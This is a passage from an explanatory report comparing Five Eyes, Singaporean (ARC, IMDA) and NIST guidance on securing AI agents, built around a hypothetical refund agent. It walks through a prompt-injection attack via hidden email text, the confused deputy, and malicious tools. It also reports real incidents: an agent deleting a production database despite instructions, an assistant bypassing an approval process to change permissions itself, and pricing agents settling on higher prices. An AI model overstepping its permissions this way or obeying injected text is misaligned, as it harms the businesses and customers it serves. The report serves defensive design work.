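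Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside systems. In the scenario, planning, retrieval and execution agents hand work to each other. A small flaw makes them replan and pass on unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false output, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread to another agent and expose sensitive data. The refund agent works alone, so most of this scenario doesn't apply to it, but it does use outside tools. The agencies note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, which gives attackers a reason to describe malicious tools persuasively.

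Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace what caused an action. For example, several agents might jointly approve a payment or update a record incorrectly. If each agent handled only part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, the organisation can't tell which component or design choice was at fault. Better logging only partly solves this. Logs of an agent's reasoning can be very long and repetitive, and the same prompt can lead to different actions, so an investigator may not be able to reproduce the error.

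Like OWASP's ten entries, the five categories overlap. The malicious email to the refund agent belongs under both behaviour, where the agencies put prompt injection, and privilege, where they put the confused deputy. The agencies refer organisations to OWASP and MITRE ATLAS for detailed threat modelling, so the five categories probably work best as headings for a first discussion. The agencies don't say how often any of these failures happens.

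### Practices at each stage

At the design stage, the agencies want each agent to have its own identity and cryptographic keys. They also want a registry of approved agents, which the operator regularly compares with the agents that are running. Developers should build in points where a person can interrupt or reverse an agent's work, and give separate functions to separate agents, with strict limits on what passes between them. They should also structure the prompt so that some instructions take priority over others. This probably helps, though the model may still fail to follow those priorities.

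During development, the agencies recommend attacking the agent in a sandbox and testing it with different tools, models and levels of autonomy. They say that input controls, including filters for prompt injection, can "partially mitigate" many common risks, which matches what is known about such filters. They also advise developers to allow only approved versions of tools and to prevent agents from changing their own privileges. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and by a person as well when the stakes are high. Approval by several agents offers less protection if they all run on the same model and read the same malicious email.

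The agencies recommend deploying agents in phases, with more access and autonomy as the operator gains experience, and less after a failure. An uncertain agent should stop and ask a person. The agencies also recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules and hard constraints that the agent cannot override. The hard constraints matter more. Crowell & Moring describes a company whose agent deleted production data while trying to fix a problem, although its system prompt told it not to guess and not to run destructive commands. This may be the incident reported in ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments*, where an agent wiped the production database of the startup PocketOS in nine seconds. A credential without permission to delete the database would have prevented the loss whatever the agent did.

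Once the agent is running, operators should monitor its tool calls, memory and internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs. A person should approve any high-impact action. The agencies specify that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, someone who used an email to manipulate the refund agent into making a payment could also use it to stop the agent from asking for permission. Operators should also limit how fast an agent can use resources, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

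### Which practices an inspector could check

An appendix lists prerequisites that organisations should meet before they introduce agents at all. The most precise is to limit entitlements to the exact resources, operations and timeframes that the agent needs. For the refund agent, the resource would be the record of the customer who wrote, the operations would be reading that record and requesting a refund on one of its orders, and the timeframe would end when the case closes. The shop still has to write these limits down, because the agencies can't know what each task needs. After that, an inspector can test them, along with several other practices:

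| Practice | Test on the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Limit entitlements by resource, operation and time | Use the agent's credential to open another customer's record, edit an order, or request a refund after the case has closed. Each attempt should fail. |
| Check authorisation at every request | Withdraw the agent's permission to issue refunds in the middle of a session. The next refund should fail. |
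| Refuse agents that are not in the registry | Connect a second agent with an unregistered key. The payment system should reject it. |
| Give the agent no write access to logs | Try to delete a log entry with the agent's credential. The attempt should fail. |
| Require a person's approval for high-impact actions | Request a $500 refund without approval. No money should move. |

Much of the remaining advice is too general to test. "Upskill the organisation to build AI literacy" could mean a degree course or a short talk. Developers should also "validate context" so that the system correctly interprets intent before it acts. This would solve a large part of the prompt injection problem, but nobody knows how to do it reliably. Some general advice is unavoidable in a document for both defence departments and shops. The lack of priorities is a bigger problem, because a small company that can implement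 only ten measures gets no help in choosing them from over 100.

The UK agency's own summary is more usable in this respect. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the agency asks organisations to decide before deployment who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. An inspector can ask the shop for those names. The agency also considers an agent unready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions.

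### Only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks

The agencies' strongest recommendation is that organisations "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest looking for alternatives to an agent, including dropping a low-value process.

The agencies advise caution mainly because nobody can yet test agents well enough. Results from existing evaluations can change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and reflect only some of the conditions of real use. The agencies write that these gaps make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Agents may also behave differently when they are being evaluated. Until methods and standards mature, the agencies say, organisations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly and put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

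This is a good argument against relying on the model's behaviour, but a weaker one against giving agents any sensitive task. As the agencies stress, the damage an agent can do also depends on its privileges. If ordinary code caps the refunds on each account, the shop can work out its largest loss per account without predicting what the model will do.

The agencies don't define "low-risk" or say whether an organisation should judge the risk before or after it adds controls. If they mean the risk before controls, it is unclear why the same document explains how to control high-impact actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. If they mean the risk that remains after controls, the recommendation means little more than "use agents only with adequate controls". The agencies' closing advice to *begin* with low-risk tasks suggests a third reading, that the limit is temporary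 and organisations can expand their use of agents as the evidence improves.

The refund agent as the shop built it would not qualify on any of these readings. The agencies name three factors for classifying an agent's actions: impact, likelihood and reversibility. One refund of $200 is a small loss, but a day of them could cost the shop over $200,000. An attack is likely because anyone can write to the agent. A refund is hard to reverse once a fraudster has withdrawn the money. The agent can also read every customer's record, which makes the task sensitive even if the agent never issues a refund.

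The shop could reasonably argue that the remaining financial risk is low if it used the refund check, a credential limited to one record and a cap on total refunds per hour. The "non-sensitive" condition is harder to meet because the agent still handles a name, an address and a purchase history. A strict reading of the word would exclude most customer support, including an agent that only sorts the emails. The shop could instead put a refund form on its website and have conventional software check the order, which is the kind of alternative the agencies have in mind.

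### How organisations and their advisers responded

Many organisations were already using agents for more than low-risk tasks. The agencies say that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* reports that most organisations give agents far more access than they can safely monitor or control. Crowell & Moring cites a Gartner prediction that the average Fortune 500 company will run 150,000 agents within two years, while only 13% of organisations believe they have adequate governance for them. Polsinelli cites a Deloitte report in which 23% of companies use agents now and 74% expect to use them at least moderately in two years.

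Mayer Brown suggests that these companies consider the recommendations alongside business priorities, the pace of innovation and their own tolerance for risk. Crowell & Moring recommends a central inventory of agents, stronger access controls and human oversight of high-risk uses, which implies that those uses will continue. Neither firm tells the companies to withdraw their agents. The analyst firm Forrester is more enthusiastic about the guidance. Its *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* praises the caution and predicts that public and private organisations will adopt the guidance, but it also promotes Forrester's own framework as the way to do so. All of these firms sell advice to companies, and none reports that a company gave up an agent because of the recommendation.

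The agencies' own messages have also varied. CISA's announcement, reproduced in HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, advises organisations to "begin with" low-risk uses but leaves out "only". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified on 10 September, keeps "only". In June the Five Eyes agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), and urged companies to adopt AI, according to Berger's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since a company can use AI to look for flaws in its software without letting the AI make payments, but a busy manager could easily take them as a change of mind.

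On 20 August the UK agency published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access among the recommended measures, and says that formal guidance will replace the interim advice. DIGIT reports that the advice is mainly for organisations that expect their agents to work with significant autonomy, and that it tells them to decide first how much autonomy the agent needs. The refund agent, for example, might need enough autonomy to read the email and find the order, but not to send the money. An agent with significant autonomy could still meet the May recommendation if it worked on a harmless task in a sealed environment.

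## Singapore's capability-based framework

The Five Eyes agencies told organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks but didn't define "low-risk". Two Singaporean frameworks help organisations assess that risk themselves. GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, publishes the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, a method for choosing technical controls. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the media and telecommunications regulator, publishes a broader guide that also covers managers, suppliers and users.

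### What the agent is able to do

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, start from capabilities, the actions an agent can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has, whereas OWASP's risk list starts from attacks and failures. They prefer this to a list of tools because many search products do the same job, while a single connection to GitHub lets an agent both read code and change it. Rules for each tool would soon be out of date. They also argue that people without technical training find it easier to think about risks that come from actions.

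Capabilities are one of three elements in ARC. The other two are the agent's components (the model, tools, instructions and memory) and the design of the system (how agents connect, what each may access and how the operator monitors them). Every agent has components and a design, so their risks apply to all agents, while capability risks apply only to agents with the capability. GovTech Singapore's *About the ARC Framework*, which describes an earlier version, makes the same split between "baseline" and capability risks.

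The draft risk register contains 46 risks. Eighteen come from components and design, such as poisoned memory or missing records of the agent's decisions. The other 28 come from capabilities:

| Capability | Risks in the register |
|---|---|
| Planning and goal management | Plans that miss the user's requirements or overlook safety |
| Agent delegation | Tasks given to the wrong agent, or delegated to get around controls |
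| Tool use | Choosing the wrong tool or misusing the right one |
| Natural language communication; multimodal understanding and generation | Offensive, controversial, false or copyrighted content, unqualified advice, leaked personal data |
| Official communication | Hiding that an AI wrote the message, inaccurate promises |
| Business transactions | Unauthorised transactions, leaked credentials |
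| Internet and search access | Prompt injection through websites, unreliable information |
| Computer use (operating a screen, mouse and keyboard) | Prompt injection through on-screen text, exposure of sensitive data |
| Other programmatic interfaces | Misuse of unfamiliar interfaces |
| Code execution | Faulty code, vulnerable or malicious code |
| File and data management | Deleted data, overloaded databases, exposure of sensitive data, prompt injection through files or data |
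| System management | Wrong settings, overloaded systems |

### How a risk leads to a control

Each risk in the register combines an element, a way of failing and a resulting hazard. The agent may fail on its own, an outsider may manipulate it, or a tool may malfunction. The hazards range from data breaches to the spread of false information. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or real cases support. This keeps the register short, but it leaves out new kinds of attack until somebody has demonstrated them.

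The organisation then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and sets a minimum for each. A risk that reaches both minimums is "relevant" and needs controls. In one worked example, a hypothetical agent called Researcher searches the web and writes reports for a company. The company sets minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through websites is relevant because it scores 4 and 5. A compromised model falls short with 3 and 1, the low likelihood reflecting the company's use of a trusted supplier. Ten of the agent's 38 applicable risks are relevant, and they lead to 17 controls. A second hypothetical agent, Vibe Coder, builds web apps for people who can't program. It has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 are relevant, partly because its owner chose a lower minimum for likelihood. The published register has only 46 risks, so these totals probably come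 from a different version.

Controls have three levels. An organisation must adopt Level 0 controls, should adopt or meaningfully adapt Level 1 controls, and should consider Level 2 controls for high-risk systems.

Human approval appears at two of these levels. "Require human approval before executing high-impact actions" is a Level 1 control for several risks, including an unreliable model and plans that overlook safety. A stricter Level 0 control for tool misuse requires explicit human confirmation before any high-impact or irreversible tool action. Approval is therefore mandatory only if the organisation itself judges tool misuse to be relevant. A developer in a hurry could avoid the requirement by scoring the likelihood as 2. Khoo and colleagues want a central governance team to check what developers declare, which makes sense for a government, but a small company has no such team.

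### The refund agent with and without refunds

The refund agent has five of the capabilities. It plans its steps, chooses between three tools, makes business transactions, calls the payment system through a programmatic interface and queries customer records. It can't write to customers, so the communication capabilities don't apply. The five capabilities carry ten risks, and the agent's components and design add 18. Three of those 18 apply only to groups of agents, and the refund agent works alone, so 25 risks remain to be scored.

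The list of capabilities does not include receiving messages from strangers, which is the agent's most dangerous feature. The shop has to look for the risk from the malicious email under prompt injection through files or data, or under the baseline risk of unsanitised input.

Suppose the shop sets both minimums at 3. The illustrative scores below list impact first and likelihood second. In the version where the agent can't issue refunds, it fills in a form with the order number and a suggested amount, and an employee decides whether to pay.

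| Risk | With refunds | Without refunds | A control for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 4, 5 | No longer applies | The agent only proposes transactions, and a separate controller executes them (Level 1) |
| Tool misuse | 4, 3 | 2, 3 | A person confirms high-impact or irreversible actions (Level 0) |
| Unreliable model | 4, 4 | 2, 4 | Evaluate several models before deployment (Level 0) |
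| Unsanitised input | 4, 5 | 3, 5 | Mark outside text and tell the model to treat it as data (Level 0) |
| Poor access control for tools | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | Limit each access token to the minimum privileges (Level 0) |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 4, 3 | 4, 3 | No access to personal data unless strictly required (Level 2) |

The agent fails the Level 0 control on human confirmation if refunds count as irreversible. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) gives payments as an example of an irreversible action, so on that reading an employee would have to confirm every refund, even one of $15. The shop could argue that small refunds are neither high-impact nor irreversible, and IMDA itself describes arrangements in which a person approves only payments above a set amount.

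The levels are a poor guide to which control would have stopped the twelve fraudulent refunds. Marking outside text is mandatory, but the model can ignore the marks. The separate controller, which could hold the shop's refund check and the payment credential, is only Level 1, and ARC doesn't specify what it should check. Another Level 1 control is "explicit user confirmation" of every transaction, but a careless developer might take the user to be the customer, which would let the attacker confirm his own refunds.

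Taking away the agent's power to issue refunds removes two capabilities and three risks, along with the requirements for a transaction controller, confirmation of transactions and fraud checks. Human confirmation is no longer mandatory either, because the agent can only read and fill in forms, which puts the risk of tool misuse below the minimum. The limits on access to records and the protection of customer data stay, since the agent can still open every customer's file. A shop could do this exercise before it builds anything, to decide whether automatic refunds are worth the extra controls. It would have to repeat the exercise if the agent also wrote the employee a summary of each case, because that adds the risk of false statements, which the employee might rely on when paying a refund.

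### IMDA's guide for organisations

Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the IMDA framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies.

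The framework has four dimensions: assess and bound the risks upfront, make humans meaningfully accountable, implement technical controls, and enable end-user responsibility. To bound an agent's powers, IMDA separates its action-space, the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, how far it decides its own steps. The shop could reduce the agent's action-space by taking away the payment tool, or reduce its autonomy by keeping the tool and making the agent follow a fixed procedure for every refund. Removing the tool is safer if the procedure exists only in the prompt. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through chat apps, IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" rules in the prompt, and prefers approval steps that the system enforces.

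IMDA also tells organisations to apply least privilege, prepare a way to take each agent offline, and stop anyone from granting an agent more permissions than they have themselves. Version 1.5 adds that conventional software with fixed steps may suit some tasks better than an agent.

In one of the new case studies, Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, set such limits by type of task. It replaced its IT help desk software with an agent and scored each type of request for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it makes a diagnosis and an engineer approves the fix. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but doesn't report how often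 the agent makes mistakes. Including password resets in the lowest tier also looks optimistic, because if an intruder obtained one and copied files, the company couldn't undo the copying by reversing the reset.

### Who is responsible

Under IMDA's framework, the organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for its actions, even though other companies supply the model, the platform and the tools. If the refund agent obeys the hidden text in an email, the shop is accountable for the refunds. IMDA advises deployers to set out security duties and performance guarantees in their contracts, and to ask suppliers for features such as narrowly scoped keys and logs of tool calls. If a supplier offers too little, IMDA advises the deployer to use something else or give the agent less access. This advice is realistic for small customers, who can rarely negotiate a model company's terms.

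Inside the organisation, leaders decide what agents may be used for and what data they may see. The product team builds, tests and monitors the agent, and the security team sets minimum safeguards and tests whether they can be broken. Employees who rely on the agent need training, partly because people tend to trust an automated system that has usually been right. Version 1.5 suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take; a reviewer who approves 300 refunds in ten minutes, for example, provides little oversight.

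IMDA wants customers to know that they are dealing with an agent, what it can decide and whom to contact if it goes wrong. This helps an honest customer dispute a refusal, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest customer, who is also an end user and could exploit knowing what the agent can decide.

### Combinations of capabilities and groups of agents

ARC traces each risk in its register to a particular element. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities can interact to create further risks, and leave these to the assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

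This is a serious gap for an agent like the shop's. Letting the agent reply to customers would give it the capability of official communication, which would add the risks of inaccurate promises and of hiding that an AI wrote the message to the register. A worse danger is that a stranger's email could make the agent look up other customers' addresses and send them back. Exposure of sensitive data is already in the register under file and data management, but an assessor who considered only the new capability might not think to raise its score. Meta's rule against combining three powers addresses this kind of case directly. IMDA's framework partly covers it by recommending taint tracing, in which the developer maps every route that untrusted data can take through the system.

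For groups of agents, ARC lists compounding errors, intercepted messages, feedback loops and bad delegation, all of which can occur inside a single system that one organisation controls. Chmura (2026), in *Agentic AI*, wrote that the first version of IMDA's framework left open questions about systemic risks beyond single organisations. Version 1.5 added a section on such risks. In one of IMDA's examples, a support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. Each could pass an ARC assessment by itself, because the conflict comes from their goals, not their capabilities. In another example, pricing agents at competing companies watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude.

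IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as separately. Joint testing is possible for the two agents in the shop, but much harder for the pricing agents, because neither company can examine the other's. IMDA also says researchers are still studying how far groups of agents create new kinds of risk.

### Evidence from use

Khoo and colleagues say that they have not yet evaluated ARC empirically, and both of their worked examples are hypothetical. They also warn that no list of controls can neutralise every threat, and they leave validation of the register's risks and controls to future work.

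The framework has official support. Khoo and colleagues developed it with feedback from the digital ministry and the national Cyber Security Agency, and IMDA refers organisations to it for a fuller list of controls. The OpenClaw case study draws on practical experience at GovTech, the Cyber Security Agency and companies including Grab and Microsoft. It advises against running OpenClaw as supplied in critical systems, including those that handle sensitive data or financial transactions. The advice is useful, but the case study doesn't test whether ARC's scores identify the agents that later cause trouble.

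Such a test would need consistent records of which agents have which capabilities and controls. GovTech's preprint *ARCvisor* (2025) describes compliance work that relies on ad hoc spreadsheets, manual audits and undocumented internal processes, and finds very few open-source tools for applying governance frameworks systematically. GovTech advises governance teams to pilot ARC on real systems before adopting it across an organisation, but Khoo and colleagues' paper contains no results from a pilot.

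## NIST's security controls and identity principles for agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working out how to apply its large set of controls for ordinary computer systems to agents, whereas Singapore's ARC framework derives its controls from what an agent can do. A separate NIST project covers identity, meaning how an agent proves what it is, whom it works for and what it may do. By early December 2026 the identity project had produced ten design principles, but NIST had not yet published its controls for agents.

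### The control catalogue and its overlays

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 security and privacy controls. US federal agencies have to use it for most of their systems, and many private companies choose to. It groups the controls into 20 families, such as access control (AC), audit and accountability (AU), and system and communications protection (SC). The wording is general because the same control has to suit a payroll database and a weather satellite. Many controls also leave blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as the period after which it must disable inactive accounts.

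No system needs every control in the catalogue. An organisation starts from a baseline, a standard set of controls for systems of low, moderate or high impact, and adjusts it. An overlay makes some of those adjustments in advance for one kind of system. It selects the relevant controls, sets some of the values they leave open and explains what their general wording means for that kind of system. An overlay for agents could, for example, require that an agent's access to a customer's record end when the case closes.

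The last column of this table illustrates what an overlay might require of the refund agent. It is not NIST's text.

| Control | General requirement, in brief | Possible version for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | Give users, and programs acting for them, only the access that their assigned tasks need | The agent's credential opens one customer's record and can request refunds on that customer's orders. It expires when the case closes. |
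| Boundary protection (SC-7) | Monitor and control communications at the system's outer boundary and at key internal ones | The agent can connect only to the mail reader, the record lookup and a refund service. Only the refund service can connect to the payment provider. |
| Protection of audit information (AU-9) | Protect logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, changes and deletion | The refund service writes the log, in storage that the agent cannot reach. |

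Under the general version of AC-6, the shop could tell an auditor that the agent's assigned task is customer support and that it needs every customer's record, because any customer might write in. The overlay closes this loophole by defining the task as a single case.

For boundary protection, the useful boundary in this case is inside the shop, between the agent and the payment provider. The usual firewall between a company and the internet would let the malicious email through, because the shop wants to receive email from customers. The control's general text already mentions internal boundaries, and an overlay would specify where the shop should put this one.

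*Agent Identity & Governance*, an anonymous reference site, also links AC-6 to agents, along with controls on accounts (AC-2) and service authentication (IA-9). The site has no official standing, but it sensibly advises removing a dangerous capability where possible rather than relying on a quota or a confirmation step, which an agent may get around.

### What the overlay project has published

NIST (2025) announced a concept paper for a series of AI overlays on 14 August 2025. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed use cases:

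- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using a system of several agents
- security controls for AI developers

The refund agent falls under the third overlay. If the shop added another agent to block suspicious refunds, it would presumably also need the overlay for several agents.

The overlays focus on confidentiality, integrity and availability, but not accountability, which Arora and Hastings consider essential for agents. This may matter little in practice, because an overlay can draw on the family of audit controls in SP 800-53. The agent overlays would have a more serious gap if they left out a way to stop an agent quickly.

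In early December 2026 the project page listed two documents, the concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI. NIST had released the outline in January for discussion at a workshop. Almost 16 months after the concept paper, NIST had not published even a draft overlay for agents. An agency that deploys an agent now has to tailor the catalogue itself, so two agencies with identical agents could reach different results.

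NIST also renamed the project on 20 October 2026, from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September requires federal departments and agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The new term does not indicate how capable a system is, so an "SI agent" in a NIST document can be as simple as the refund agent. NIST has not altered its older documents, so searches for its work on agents need both terms.

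### The identity project

NIST's work on agent identity is part of its AI Agent Standards Initiative. The practical work takes place at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre that builds and documents example security systems with commercially available technology. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The proposal covers auditing and the mitigation of prompt injection but excludes language models that work without tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*.

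Much of the proposal consists of questions. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST asked whether an agent should keep one identity or have a separate one for each task. A lasting identity would let the shop compare the refund agent's behaviour in March and June, but an identity for each task would give a thief less to steal. The shop could get most of both benefits by giving the agent one lasting identity and a new credential for every case.

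NIST received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said standards are normally much more mature when the centre starts this kind of project. More respondents wanted to adapt existing standards than to design new ones. NIST decided to cover agents that consumers use as well as agents inside companies.

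The work is at an early stage. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that in September the centre outlined a demonstration of agents in software development and operations. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as "soliciting comments", and NIST now reviews feedback continuously instead of setting deadlines.

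### Delegation and short-lived credentials

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes what goes wrong when companies deploy agents in a hurry. Employees often give an agent their own password. The agent can then do everything the employee can do, and the log records every action under the employee's name. Other companies give the agent an API key, a fixed string of characters that a service accepts from anyone who presents it. These keys often give broad access, last for months and sit unprotected in configuration files.

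With delegation, the agent has its own identity instead of a shared password, and a credential that allows it to act for a particular person or organisation within certain limits. OAuth, the standard behind most "sign in with" buttons, already supports this. A company's authorisation server issues a token, a small signed file that lists what its holder may do. The Token Exchange extension allows the token to identify both the agent and the party it acts for. When the refund agent opens a record, the database can then log that the agent opened it on behalf of the support department.

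A short-lived credential limits the damage from theft. If the refund agent's token expires after ten minutes, a copy found in a log file the next day is useless. A thief could still use the token within those ten minutes, because most tokens work for whoever holds them. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), requires the agent to sign each request with a private key that never leaves its machine. A service that checks the signature will reject a stolen token from anyone without the key.

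These protections fail if an attacker can forge tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers forged tokens with a stolen signing key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency. The playbook, NIST IR 8587, covers how to protect signing keys, set token lifetimes, and revoke and check tokens. It makes cloud providers responsible for guarding their keys and customers responsible for reviewing permissions. If the shop rents its authorisation server, the provider must protect the key, but the shop is still at fault if it requests tokens that give access to every customer's record.

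Delegation and short-lived tokens don't stop the attack in the malicious email. The genuine refund agent reads the email while its token is valid, then requests the twelve refunds itself.

### The ten tenets

Booth, Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST and Tom Clancy of the research organisation MITRE set out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published on 27 October 2026. NIST intends them as a starting blueprint for agent identity systems in companies and consumer services. Biometric Update summarises the principles in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

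Every agent should have an accountable identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. The refund agent therefore can't share an account with the shop's billing scripts, and the shop's records must show which manager launched it.

The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The token for a single case makes access minimal and temporary. To make it revocable, the shop also needs a way to cancel a token before it expires. If a token remains valid for ten minutes and nobody can cancel it, an employee who notices the fraudulent refunds after one minute can't stop the rest without some other way to block payments.

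People should be involved when the stakes are higher, but NIST's August post warns against asking them too often. Attackers already send people repeated login requests until they approve one to make the requests stop. Similarly, users who are constantly asked for permission by an agent learn to click "allow" without reading. One possible answer NIST mentions is a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance. That could work for a long office task, but it would work less well for refunds, because each refund depends on an email that has not arrived yet.

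The tenets also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try. The shop's refund check keeps the two separate if it runs outside the model. NIST states that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

Finally, the agent's actions should go into a tamper-evident log that the agent cannot alter. The rolling hash in OWASP's Agent Control Standard is one way to make later changes visible. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the system receiving an agent's request should keep the log, and that the agent's own account is only a claim. If the refund agent wrote the log, the entry for each fraudulent refund might read "approved by supervisor", because the agent accepted the email as genuine. The refund service would record only that it received a request and found no approval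 on file.

Organisations apply the tenets according to the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. This is reasonable, since an agent that books meeting rooms needs much less protection than one that makes payments. But it means the tenets don't set a minimum that an inspector could enforce.

### Stopping the confused deputy

According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy takes four of the tenets in combination: delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. The attacker behind the twelve fraudulent refunds would meet each in turn:

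1. The customer signs in and sends the message through the shop's website. The authorisation server issues the agent a token that names the agent, the support department it acts for and the customer's account. (Delegation)
2. The token allows the agent to read that account and to request refunds on its orders, and nothing else. (Least privilege)
3. The model believes the hidden text and requests the first refund. The request goes to the refund service, which holds the shop's rules and the payment credential. The agent can't change either. (Policy separation)
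4. The refund service looks up the order, finds no return or failed delivery, and refuses. It gives the same answer for the other eleven orders, because it never reads the email. (Deterministic access decisions)

Removing any one of the four would make an attack possible again. Without delegation, the refund service could verify that the agent sent the request but not which customer the case concerned, so the attacker could get the agent to request store credit for a stranger's returned parcel. Without least privilege, the agent could read every customer's record and put one customer's address in another's file. If the rules were in the agent's prompt, the agent might follow the attacker's text instead. And if a second language model read the same email and made the decision, the attacker might fool both models.

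The sign-in in step 1 changes how the shop works, because the original agent accepts ordinary email. Anyone can forge a sender's address or write from an account the shop has never seen. The shop could keep email for questions and require a sign-in for refunds, though this would inconvenience customers who have forgotten their passwords.

Some legitimate refunds, such as one for a parcel that arrived broken, will fail the automatic check. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by a developer of such systems, describes a form of approval that would suit these cases. The developer's team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly,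 although nobody had attacked it.

In the developer's proposed design, a person sees exactly what the agent will submit, and the approval covers only that submission. For a broken parcel, the approval record would name the agent, the account, the order and a refund of $190. The refund service compares the request with the record and accepts it once. If the connection fails and the agent sends the same request again, the service returns the original reference number and doesn't pay twice. Unused approvals expire. For larger sums, the employee has to confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a physical security key, so that the agent can't approve its own request.

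These measures control who may request what, but they don't verify the facts behind a request. If the attacker sends back twelve empty boxes and the warehouse scans them as returns, the refund service will find twelve valid returns. It would pay for one and hold the others for a person to review, because the shop limits refunds to $200 per account in 30 days. One reader argues similarly in the comments under NIST's August post that permissions control an agent's reach but not what it does with a permission. That is true, though a narrow enough payment permission leaves little room for misuse. The objection is stronger for an agent that writes software, because permission to edit one file allows many different harmful edits.

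### What present standards lack

NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and the identity project is partly meant to close that gap. According to the August post, OAuth, DPoP and SPIFFE (a standard for giving programs verifiable identities) are available now. Rich Authorization Requests are also available, and they let a token allow one action on one resource, such as a refund on a single order, where older tokens might allow "payments" in general. The shop could build most of the arrangement above with these standards today.

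Chains of agents are harder to manage. Suppose the refund agent hands a case to a fraud-checking agent, which asks a third agent to look up the delivery. Each agent should receive no more authority than the one before it, and the last system in the chain should still be able to identify which customer's case started it. NIST mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as one way to pass on this information. There may be no standard for human approval, only practices that companies are now working out.

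NIST plans to test the tenets in demonstrations and then publish a practice guide in its SP 1800 series, with example designs and build instructions. Until then, the tenets are expert advice informed by several hundred responses, without published results from agents under attack. The agencies' incident practices of October 2026, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, are a separate document for organisations that train or evaluate agents.

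Consumers' own agents are the least settled case. A customer might give a personal assistant the password to a shop account and tell it to get a refund for a late parcel. The assistant signs in as the customer, so the shop can't tell the two apart or find out what the customer authorised. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is looking at credentials that would identify an agent and tie it to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases. NIST also expects people to keep sharing passwords with their agents unless the secure method is just as easy.

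## ETSI's baseline of minimum requirements

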